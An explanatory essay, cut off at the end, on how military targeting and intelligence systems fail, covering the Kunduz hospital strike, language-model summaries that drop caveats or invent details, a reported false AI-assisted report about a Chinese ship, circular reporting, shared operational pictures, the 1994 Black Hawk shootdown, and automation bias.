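On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The Taliban had captured the city, and US special forces were helping Afghan troops retake it. The crew lost a connection, and people replaced the missing information with guesses that seemed reasonable to them. No enemy deception was involved. The fullest account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

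The aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, without charts of the hospital or other protected sites. An officer emailed the hospital's location to the crew at 18:47, but the aircraft's satellite link failed and the email never arrived. Nobody checked that the crew had received it, and nobody passed on the location by radio, which still worked. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, the failure also cut off text chat and live video, so headquarters couldn't see what the crew saw.

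The intended target was a compound of the Afghan intelligence service, which the ground force believed the Taliban held. An American controller on the ground relayed the correct coordinates. But the crew had moved the aircraft several miles away to avoid a missile threat, and from there its sensor pointed to an open field about 330 metres from the target. The crew looked nearby for a more likely target and found a large compound with people walking about, which was the hospital. They asked the controller whether this was the target, and he confirmed it about 15 seconds later. He couldn't see either compound, and his video receiver wasn't working. The crew didn't know that he was relying on a description from Afghan soldiers.

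When the aircraft was back over the city, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again. This time the system pointed to the right compound. He told the crew and asked for confirmation before they declared anyone hostile. But the navigator told the controller only that the coordinates had led to an open field, so the controller never learned that the crew were looking at two different compounds.

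The controller replied that the target had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, a description the ground commander had received through an interpreter. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, and the real target had a vehicle gate only on the south. The crew decided that the hospital was the better match. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, later said they had become "fixated on the physical description", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF hospital a tragic but avoidable accident, Pentagon finds* (2015). Apart from the gate's position, the description would have fitted many compounds in Kunduz, so the match was weak evidence that the precise coordinates were wrong.

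The ground commander was also mistaken when he authorised the strike. He believed that an Afghan convoy was near the target and under fire, partly because he heard shooting and partly because of vehicle icons on his display. Investigators thought that the icons might have been out of date. The convoy was still at the airfield, about nine kilometres from the target, and nobody was shooting at it.

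The crew radioed the coordinates to headquarters less than a minute before they opened fire at 02:08, and nobody acknowledged the message. Doctors Without Borders telephoned at 02:19 to say that an airstrike was hitting the hospital. The hospital was marked on the special operations headquarters' common operational picture, but an officer there did not realize until 02:33 that the crew was firing on it, and the firing continued until 02:38. The investigation counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders later put the number at 42.

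A working link might not have prevented the attack. The investigators thought that someone at headquarters watching the gunship's video would, with "reasonable certainty", have recognised the hospital. That may be too confident, because the same headquarters believed that the Afghans were going to a prison elsewhere in the city and had sent a drone to watch it. Campbell also set aside several of the investigation's general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the attack to human errors, made worse by failures of process and equipment. Putting human error first seems right, because after the link failed the aircraft's own system still showed the crew the correct compound, and they had a working radio they could have used to ask about it.

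### More sources and more ways in

Platforms such as Maven can combine military sensor data with commercial and public data. Commercial satellites and AIS receivers cover places that military sensors do not. Homeland Security Newswire argues that combining these sources also makes analysts easier to mislead, and cites a Chinese merchant ship that US forces nearly boarded after an AI system with access to both kinds of data misled analysts. Public data can be very easy to contaminate. Organisers of simulated sailing races fed imaginary boats into a public AIS site, apparently without meaning to deceive anyone, and such sites pass their data on to professional services.

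Diverse sources make deception harder. A forger who fakes a warship's position on AIS can still be exposed by radar satellites, photographs of the real ship in port, and perhaps a webcam. Open or commercial sources provided most of the evidence against the false warships. If three independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a fake, only one fake in eight will get past all of them, but as many as one in two may if all three checks depend on the same GPS signal.

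Whether more sources make deception easier or harder depends on how the software combines them. If a single source is enough to add a symbol to the map, each new source gives an opponent another way to insert a fake. With five independent sources, each with a 2 per cent chance of carrying a fake on a given day, the chance of at least one fake is about 10 per cent. If the software instead requires two sources to agree, the opponent has to produce two consistent fakes, but can remove a real object from the map by jamming one of the two sensors that detect it. Showing unconfirmed reports with a clear mark limits both risks, provided that officers don't filter them out.

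Cross-checking also takes time. The radar satellites that exposed the false warships imaged any given place in Europe about every other day. In November 2020, AIS showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. The track had the same pattern as the false ones, but it was so short that there was no satellite image to check it against.

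## Intelligence reports written by language models

Commanders get much of their information from written reports as well as from the map. The map can show three hostile battalions by a bridge, but analysts have to explain why they expect the battalions to cross and how sure they are. Some analysts now use a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, to search the files and draft the explanation. The draft reads smoothly even when the files don't support it.

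### From a question to an answer

Suppose the officer watching the bridge types, "Can enemy tanks cross the bridge?" The model's training data doesn't include this week's reports, so the software has to find them first. The usual method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the stored documents into short passages, and a second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same with the question and compares its vector $q$ with each passage's vector $p$:

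$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the passage and the question are about similar things. The score doesn't measure whether the passage is true or recent. The software gives the highest-scoring passages (three in this invented example) to the language model, with an instruction to answer from them.

| Passage | Similarity | Passed to the model |
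|---|---|---|
| Engineers' survey, last year: the bridge can carry 60 tonnes | 0.84 | Yes |
| Patrol report, Monday: enemy tanks are 3 km from the bridge | 0.81 | Yes |
| Drone analyst, Tuesday: the eastern span is likely damaged, but smoke hid part of it | 0.77 | Yes |
| Radio intercept, Wednesday: "the crossing at 4417 won't hold anything heavy" | 0.52 | No |

The model then writes, "The bridge can carry tanks of up to 60 tonnes. Its eastern span is damaged, but engineers could repair it within 12 hours."

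This short answer omits the intercept, the newest and most useful source, because the speaker used a grid number instead of the word "bridge" and the passage ranked too low. It also drops the drone analyst's doubt. The analyst used the word "likely", which US intelligence standards define as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. That leaves at least a 20 per cent chance that the span was sound.

The third error is the figure of 12 hours, which appears in none of the passages. The model gives each possible next word a probability, based on its training and the text in front of it, and picks a probable one. After "could repair it within", a number of hours is very probable, and the procedure doesn't require that number to come from a source.

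Many systems link each sentence to a source passage. If the officer opens the link behind "damaged", they can see the word "likely" and read about the smoke. But no link leads to the intercept, because the model never received it.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. An officer who asks for evidence that tanks can cross will tend to retrieve passages that suggest they can. The model may then reinforce the officer's expectation. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gave people false confidence and kept them within their existing biases.

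### How often summaries go wrong

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They checked whether the summaries dropped the originals' caution, for example by changing "the drug worked in this trial" to "the drug works". Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, made the findings broader in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when told to be accurate. In a separate comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

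For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found major factual problems, including invented and outdated details, in 20 per cent of the answers, and serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent.

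Neither study used intelligence reports, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so these rates can't be applied directly to military systems. Newer models probably invent fewer details. It's less certain that they keep more of the caveats, because the newer models Peters and Chin-Yee tested tended to generalise more than the older ones.

Even at a low error rate, errors accumulate over a long report, as they do over the years in a target database. If 2 per cent of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, a report with 20 statements has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error.

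### The models in use

Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US forces in the war against Iran used Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, to sift satellite data, intercepted signals and other material and flag potential targets for commanders. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

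In late February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but US forces kept using Claude against Iran during a six-month phase-out (Fortune, 2026). Claude had until recently been the only model authorised in classified settings, so the Pentagon depended heavily on it and had little experience of using other models there.

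The Pentagon now has several suppliers besides OpenAI. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported agreement in February to use Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and partnerships with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. These agreements don't show which model now answers questions typed into Maven. Engadget calls the ban on Anthropic brief, so Claude may still be in use somewhere.

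A new supplier reduces the risk of losing access, but its model has different weaknesses. For example, users who have learned to distrust the old model's dates may find that the new model gets dates right but omits caveats, a fault that tests of the old model's summaries won't reveal.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship before officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

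The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. That intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

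CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

Four sources told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), fewer sources supported the most alarming details. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation just before it began, after looking more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it.

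Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's story doesn't explain how the error was found. If every report that could lead to a boarding gets this kind of examination, the system worked, though late. But if the error was found only because one officer happened to question the report, the next false report may get through.

The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. It didn't respond to CNN, and an official later told The Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations but is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". US Central Command didn't immediately reply to AFP, the news agency whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

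Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relies on public reports, so it doesn't independently confirm either case.

Some details have changed in retelling. Homeland Security Newswire writes that the supposed components were going to Iran, but AFP notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. CNN also couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying. One of its sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and judged that it "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would have been dangerous, but China might have only protested.

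The published accounts also don't explain how the chatbot went wrong. It may have retrieved a passage about another ship, stated somebody's suspicion as fact, or invented the nuclear link. The senators' letter mentions "potential AI-hallucination", which would mean the chatbot invented the link. Each error would need a different fix. For example, a better search might find the right passage but wouldn't stop a model from dropping a caveat.

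Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a war-gaming centre at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while seeing less of where the data came from. In the ship case, the second use of AI, to write the report, may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst writing it without AI would have had to state the evidence for nuclear components, and might have noticed that it was missing.

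Outlook India reports that CNN's sources described similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence community, as well as pressure on analysts to work faster. Several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Officials said there was no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. These are impressions from unnamed people, and they don't show how many false reports other analysts caught before passing them on.

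### One rumour, three reports

A false report can do further damage once it is filed, because later searches will find it. In another invented example, an informant tells a patrol on Monday that his cousin saw enemy bridging equipment in a wood near the river. The patrol grades the report D4 under the NATO system, which rates a source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. This grade means that the source is not usually reliable and the information is doubtful.

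Suppose a patrol report contains a rumour that the enemy has bridging equipment in a wood, and the rumour is given a credibility grade of 4. On Tuesday, a language model includes the rumour in a daily summary but omits the grade. On Wednesday, another officer uses the summary to generate a briefing, and the software saves both documents. On Thursday, a third officer asks whether the enemy has bridging equipment. The search returns the patrol report, the summary and the briefing, and the model answers that three reports from three different days place the equipment in the wood. The officer may then raise the grade to 1, which means "confirmed by other sources", even though all three documents repeat the same rumour.

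Some arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the officer initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the equipment was there, or odds of 1 to 9. If the informant is twice as likely to tell this story when it is true as when it is false, his report doubles the odds. In general, $n$ independent reports that each multiply the odds by $L$ give a probability $P$ where

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{9} \times L^n$$

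With one report and $L = 2$, the probability rises to 18 per cent. If the officer counts three reports, it rises to 47 per cent, although no new information has arrived since Monday. Losing the grade makes the error larger. If each of the three documents reads like the work of a fairly good source, with $L = 5$, the probability reaches 93 per cent.

Circular reporting occurs when analysts mistake repeated copies of the same information for independent confirmation. Fusion software makes the same mistake when it counts a returning track as a new observation. Circular reporting can happen without AI, as it did in 2001 and 2002, when the CIA issued three reports about an alleged deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. All three came from one foreign intelligence service, whose information went back to forged documents. Language models produce such copies faster and reword each one, so a search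 for identical text won't find them.

A provenance record would have exposed the copies by the river.

| Document | What it says | Source in the provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol report, Monday | An informant's cousin saw bridging equipment in the wood (D4) | The informant, second-hand |
| Daily summary, Tuesday | Bridging equipment is reportedly in the wood | Monday's patrol report |
| Briefing, Wednesday | The enemy has bridging equipment in the wood | Tuesday's summary |

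Software that followed these links could show the officer that three documents rely on one informant, who didn't see the equipment himself. It could also show the original grade beside the answer. This works only if the links stay attached to a paragraph when an officer copies it into a slide or sends it to another headquarters.

Even when a report keeps the links to its sources, they may not show whether those sources are independent. If two informants heard the story from the same cousin and didn't mention him, the record would show two sources. Intelligence services also hide their sources' identities, sometimes from one another, so an officer may not be allowed to find out that two reports came from the same person. Sending a drone to look at the wood would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the cousin.

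### The exercise that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence command, NORAD, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The attack was a recorded exercise scenario, which had also gone out to other headquarters by mistake. American air-defence aircraft took off in response, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

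The same computer system had supplied the false attack to every headquarters, so comparing their screens would not have exposed the error. Officers instead checked the early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch, and the ground radars, which detect missiles in flight. Neither had detected an attack. The exercise data had entered the system after the point where the sensors' reports arrived, so it had not affected the sensors' own data.

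According to a US diplomatic account from the time, cited by Eurasia Review, the checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The aircraft, which carried no nuclear weapons, returned, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. American diplomats had reason to stress how well the safeguards worked, but even without the checks, it would soon have been clear that the warning was false because no missiles arrived.

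The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had a harder time checking the report, because no satellite can detect what is in a closed container. They had to go back to the intelligence that the chatbot had used. If the analyst had also relied on the chatbot to record that intelligence, the officials might have had nothing to compare the report with.

Armed forces now use AI to plan and write exercises, so fictional events can enter real files in new ways. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical chain in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, the officer at the end sees three consistent products about a strike that never happened. The article recommends that exercise directors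 deliberately remove the label from a fictional event and record what the systems block and what reaches a human.

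## What happens when many headquarters share one picture

A false report on a shared display can mislead every headquarters at once. But supporters of networked forces expected shared displays to help people act together, because everyone who saw the same symbols would understand the situation in the same way. Experiments with command teams only partly support this.

### Different readings of the same map

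In June 2004, at Fort Knox, Kentucky, the US Army simulated an attack across a river. The commanders of a division-sized force, its brigades and one of its battalions used software that gave them a common operational picture. Sterling and Burns (2005), in *Battle Command Teams’ Workload, Situational Understanding, and Shared Mental Models*, asked each commander to pick the two most serious threats to the operation from a list of 22, such as enemy artillery, friendly supply or the terrain, and scored how well the answers matched, from 0 to 100 per cent.

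The division commander and his brigade commanders mostly scored between 20 and 30 per cent, and they improved little during the experiment. Two people picking at random would share about 9 per cent of their choices, so the commanders did only somewhat better than chance. Yet they rated their own understanding at about 5 out of 7.

One afternoon, the division commander was discussing how to take a nearby ridge when he moved on to preparations for a battle two days away. His brigade commanders didn't seem to notice the change and kept thinking about the ridge. On another day, staff thought they had detected a large armoured force about to attack a battalion's flank, but the force turned out to be much smaller. The battalion commander then saw it as an easy target for his long-range weapons. His company commanders, who knew less about those weapons, still considered it a serious threat.

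The battalion team usually agreed most. Its commanders had a smaller area to watch, several of them sat close together, and they held long in-person reviews at the end of each day. Some company commanders, who took part from Georgia and missed these reviews, agreed less with the others. This suggests conversation helped, but Sterling and Burns couldn't separate its effect from those of training and experience. The teams were also new, and no comparison team worked without the shared picture. Some disagreement was reasonable, since a helicopter commander and a supply commander may face different dangers.

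*Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes a similar problem in experiments by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Between 2004 and 2007, soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles using a shared display. Researchers knew both what was true and what information the soldiers had. Commanders interpreted the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. They often thought their subordinates understood their intentions because everyone could see the same screen, but the subordinates couldn't work them out from the picture.

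In one of the DARPA experiments, only three of seven conversations improved the commander's understanding. Two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a mistaken reading. Seven conversations are a small sample, but the last result has a plausible explanation. If a commander suggests that the enemy is retreating and nobody objects, the commander may take the silence as agreement. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for a related failure, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement.

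In *Unified command?*, Wolbers (2024) tested how conversation affected 112 Dutch fire commanders. All watched the same five videos of a warehouse fire and answered true-or-false questions about it. Some worked alone, some consulted a partner after each video, and others talked with a partner throughout.

| How they worked | Median score, all questions | Median score, questions about meaning |
|---|---|---|
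| Alone | 73 | 75 |
| Consulting after each video | 70 | 77 |
| Talking throughout | 67 | 70 |

These results are preliminary. The videos gave both partners the same facts, whereas commanders on opposite sides of a burning building would have more to tell each other. Still, the scores support Wolbers's advice that a second commander should study the scene alone before talking to the first.

### Where a common display helps

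A common display can help when each person has facts that the other needs. *The Effect of a Shared Tactical Picture on Distributed Decision Making* (2022), a master's thesis, tested this with 14 pairs of novices who had 15 minutes to identify 24 ships together. One partner had a radar and the other had three drones. The median score was 33 per cent correct when both partners could see all the sensor data and 27 per cent when each could see only their own, a gain of one or two ships.

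The thesis also describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In 2007, Huber and colleagues found that teams searching for targets were more accurate when they could look up one another's sensor data. In 2016, Marusich and colleagues found that a common picture didn't improve the decisions of two-person teams, who spent time second-guessing each other.

In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robot operators rated their mutual understanding at 5.8 on average when they sat together with a shared interface, 5.5 when they sat apart with one, and 4.2 when they sat together without one. This suggests that the interface mattered more than sitting together. But the operators were rating themselves, and the Fort Knox commanders also rated themselves highly while disagreeing about the main threats.

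The tasks may explain much of the difference. The people identifying ships mainly needed data from their partner's sensors, while the Fort Knox commanders already had a common picture and needed to know what their colleagues thought it meant. *FireOPS* (2026), a paper on emergency-response software, cites Steen-Tveit and Munkvold, who argue that this kind of understanding also requires mutual respect and trust.

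### Tailored views and withheld information

In a system that builds tailored views from common data, each record has labels showing its classification level and which countries' officers may read it. The software compares these labels with the user's clearance, nationality and role, and removes whatever the user may not see. It then applies the user's own filters, such as a limit on the age of reports.

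Kott and colleagues favour tailored views because people with different jobs need different information to reach the same understanding. But tailored views can also hide a disagreement. For example, a shared database might list three enemy battalions near a bridge. An American brigade commander hides reports more than four hours old, while an allied commander keeps them but may not have access to American intercepts. The two could then see different numbers of battalions without realising it.

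| Enemy battalion | Evidence | American screen | Allied screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| North of the bridge | Drone video, 10 minutes old | Shown | Shown |
| At the bridge | Drone video, 5 hours old | Hidden by the age filter | Shown |
| South of the bridge | American radio intercept, 1 hour old | Shown | Withheld |

Each commander sees two battalions, so when they compare numbers by telephone, they agree. The American then says, "We'll take the northern one, and you take the southern one." The ally prepares to fight the battalion at the bridge, which is the southern one on the allied screen. Nobody prepares for the battalion south of the bridge, which the American believes the ally has covered. Reading out grid references would reveal the mistake, but commanders who think they are looking at the same map have little reason to do so.

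Combining sources makes permissions harder to manage. If software merges drone video with an American-only intercept, the resulting track usually takes the intercept's stricter label. An ally may then lose access to the whole track, including the part that came from the drone, unless the system keeps a second version without the intercept.

Countries withhold information for good reasons, such as protecting an informant or hiding what their sensors can do. During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999, the United States kept its stealth aircraft on a separate schedule that most allies couldn't see. An allied controller who spotted one on radar would have had no schedule entry to match it with. NATO has its own version of Maven, so an American and an ally who both use Maven may not see the same data.

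### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American and allied officers and Kurdish staff through a no-fly zone that the fighters were protecting. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft with a crew of 19 was controlling the air traffic. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, analysed the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

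Several people had information that could have prevented the attack, but none of them put it all together.

| Who | What they knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AWACS controller for aircraft on their way to the zone | The helicopters had entered the zone | He didn't hand them over to the controller for the zone |
| AWACS controller for the zone | The fighters had found an unidentified aircraft on radar | He didn't warn the pilots about the helicopters |
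| Helicopter crews | Their own position and route | They were on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used the wrong identification code for the zone |
| Fighter pilots | Slow aircraft were flying ahead of them | They expected no friendly aircraft in the zone before them, and their schedule didn't give the helicopters' times |

The lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact to the AWACS, and the controller replied that he saw nothing there. When the pilot called again, the AWACS screens showed signals from the helicopters. The controller confirmed that something was there but didn't say it was friendly. The pilots flew past for a look and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Hinds, which Iraq also flew. When the leader asked his wingman to confirm this, the wingman replied "tally two", which meant only that he could see two aircraft, but the leader took it as confirmation.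 The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

Snook argued that sharing responsibility among so many people had weakened it. The AWACS carried supervisors and experienced instructors as well as controllers, and several of them could see the helicopters' symbols. Each could assume that somebody else was tracking the helicopters.

Extra observers can make it less likely that anyone checks an unidentified aircraft. If one officer watching alone would check it 90 per cent of the time, it would go unchecked 10 per cent of the time. If five officers are watching and each checks only 20 per cent of the time because they trust the others to do it, the chance that nobody checks is $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent.

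Snook also described "practical drift", in which people gradually move away from written procedures because their own habits work better day to day. The rules required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters regularly went in first. Controllers also routinely left helicopters on the radio frequency for aircraft outside the zone. These habits caused little trouble until the fighter pilots relied on the written rule.

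This explanation fits the evidence well, but Snook was working backwards from a disaster. The same habits had existed on many days when nothing went wrong, so the case can't show how often they lead to accidents. Individual mistakes mattered too, especially the pilots' failure to recognise the helicopters. A military court acquitted the only officer it tried, a supervisor on the AWACS.

### Three reviewers and one record

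Even if every reviewer does check, they may all miss the same error. Suppose three officers review proposed targets, and each catches 70 per cent of the mistakes. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss a given mistake is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7 per cent. Out of 1,000 mistakes, 27 would get through.

Now suppose that all three rely on the same database record, and that 30 per cent of the mistakes cannot be detected from it. Each reviewer still catches 70 per cent, but they all catch the same ones, so 300 mistakes get through. This is a correlated error, the same mistake made by several people or systems because they depend on the same source. Unlike groupthink, it can happen even if the reviewers never meet or try to agree.

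Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Let $h$ be the share of mistakes that the common record hides from everyone, and let $m$ be each officer's chance of missing one of the others. If the officers miss those independently, the share that gets past all three is

$$h + (1-h)m^3$$

In the table, each officer always catches 70 per cent of all mistakes, so only the overlap changes.

| Mistakes hidden from everyone | Mistakes that get past all three, per 1,000 |
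|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 10% | 110 |
| 20% | 202 |
| 30% | 300 |

If even a tenth of the mistakes cannot be detected from the shared record, about four times as many get through as when the reviewers are fully independent. Adding reviewers who use the same record cannot reduce the total below those 100 undetectable mistakes. In the worst case, all three reviewers miss the same 300 mistakes, and a fourth reviewer like them would catch nothing new. A less skilled reviewer with a separate source, such as recent satellite images, who caught half of the remaining mistakes would cut the total from 300 to 150.

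These calculations cover errors in the evidence, but shared software can also lead people to misread good evidence in the same way. If three headquarters use the same detector, it may misclassify the same timber lorry as a launcher at all three. Three officers who ask the same language model about an ambiguous report may also get the same wrong interpretation.

### One platform or several

Croxton reported that Maven has already replaced several older data-analysis systems. Whether this removes useful checks depends on where the older systems got their information. If they all copied the same target database, an officer learned little more from consulting three of them than from consulting one. If one had its own analysts or sensors, replacing it could remove the only source that would have exposed an error.

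The school in Minab is evidence for connecting systems, because separate ones preserved an analyst's 2019 note about the site but kept it from the people who needed it. A single platform would have helped if it had shown both the note and the official entry and marked the conflict between them, but not if it had automatically discarded the note in favor of the official entry.

A single platform can also speed up coordination. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Maven lets users identify targets, compare possible responses and follow the results without changing systems. Staff then have fewer chances to copy a coordinate wrongly, and two headquarters are less likely to argue over different versions of the same report.

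Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the Pentagon decided in March to make Maven a formal programme with more stable funding. It also reports that a 2025 Army agreement combined 75 existing contracts with Palantir, Maven's maker. This may simplify purchasing, but it makes the Army more dependent on one company.

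A common reporting format can leave out information that doesn't fit it. The Marines' reporting application in Maven, called ODIN, became compulsory on 7 July. Marines enter structured data instead of written accounts, and software combines the entries on a central dashboard (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). This makes it easy to count units short of fuel. But a lieutenant who would once have written that a village seemed unusually quiet may find no field for that, and headquarters may never hear about it.

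Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the broader danger "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that if everyone uses similar AI, fewer people will notice something new or deceptive that the software misses. They don't measure this effect, but the reviewer calculation shows how it could happen. Separate software wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since two companies may train their models on much the same data. A shared platform can still preserve disagreement if it keeps independent sources apart and lets analysts record different interpretations.

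A single platform is also an attractive target, because a stolen account could reveal far more than a captured paper map. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that attackers were sending fake security updates containing malware to users of Delta, the country's digital battlefield map.

Physical damage is another risk. When Ukraine's government approved Delta in 2023, it allowed the system's cloud servers to be located abroad, beyond the reach of most Russian missiles, but soldiers still need a connection to them. The Pentagon wants to put computing equipment in containers close to the fighting, according to Harper. Local equipment could keep a headquarters working when its link fails, though its picture would gradually diverge from everyone else's.

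### Who makes the decision

A detailed picture can tempt a general to do a captain's job. The American writer P. W. Singer, in *Tactical Generals* (2009), describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone video of a compound, then ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. A milder version appeared in the DARPA experiments that Kott and colleagues describe. More than half of all decisions were about getting more information, and in many cases the commander took over managing the sensors and left other tasks to subordinates.

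Decisions can take longer when a senior commander makes them for company commanders. If 12 companies each need one decision an hour and the senior commander spends ten minutes on each, only six get made an hour, and 18 are waiting after three hours. The 12 company commanders could each make their own decision in the same ten minutes. They may also know things that the video doesn't show, such as how tired their soldiers are.

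Yet senior involvement can prevent mistakes. In Kunduz in 2015, the hospital was marked on the display at headquarters, and an officer there could have stopped the gunship's crew by noticing sooner what they were firing on. This works only if somebody is clearly responsible for watching. Otherwise, the crew may take headquarters' silence as approval, while headquarters assumes that the crew has checked the target.

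Supporters of shared displays instead expect junior commanders to act on their own when an opportunity appears or a radio fails. To do this well, they also need to know what the senior commander wants. A captain who sees an undefended bridge might capture it without knowing that the general wants the enemy to retreat across it. Kott and colleagues suggest that staff who don't understand the commander's intentions may be less likely to take the initiative, even when they see the same picture.

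Delta could support either way of working. A small unit can use it to spot an approaching column without waiting for headquarters to describe it. Headquarters can use the same information to tell the unit exactly where to go. No public study appears to have measured which happens more often. To find out, researchers could compare who approved strikes and troop movements, and how long each decision took, before and after a brigade began using Delta.

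## When operators and commanders trust the system too much or too little

Whoever makes the decision also has to judge how far to rely on the software. Suppose a detector marks a vehicle near the bridge as a missile launcher, but the drone video shows that it is a crane. An officer who follows the wrong advice and nominates it as a launcher makes what psychologists call an error of commission. Now suppose the detector misses a launcher that is plain to see in the video. An officer who would have found it without the software, but doesn't look because nothing is marked, makes an error of omission. Both errors are forms of automation bias, or relying on software too much.

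Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject an automated output that is more reliable than their own judgement. An officer might ignore a detector all week because its first alert turned out to be a timber lorry, even though it finds launchers more reliably than he does. Calibrated trust would mean relying on the detector as much as its accuracy in the current conditions justifies.

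### When to follow the system

Suppose an officer has to say whether aircraft are friendly or hostile and is right 80 per cent of the time. A decision-support system is right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of his. If $h$ is the officer's accuracy and $s$ is the system's, then when they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{s(1-h)}{s(1-h)+h(1-s)} = \frac{0.18}{0.18+0.08} \approx 69\%$$

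The officer should switch to the system's answer unless he has a special reason to be sure of his own. Across 100 aircraft, switching would correct 18 of his mistakes and make 8 of his right answers wrong. So a person who follows wrong advice hasn't necessarily trusted the system too much.

If haze cuts the system's accuracy to 60 per cent and leaves the officer's unchanged, the chance that the system is right when they disagree falls to 27 per cent. He should then keep his own answer, even though the screen looks the same. In practice, officers rarely know their own accuracy or the system's in the conditions they are in.

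### Why a good system's errors are hard to catch

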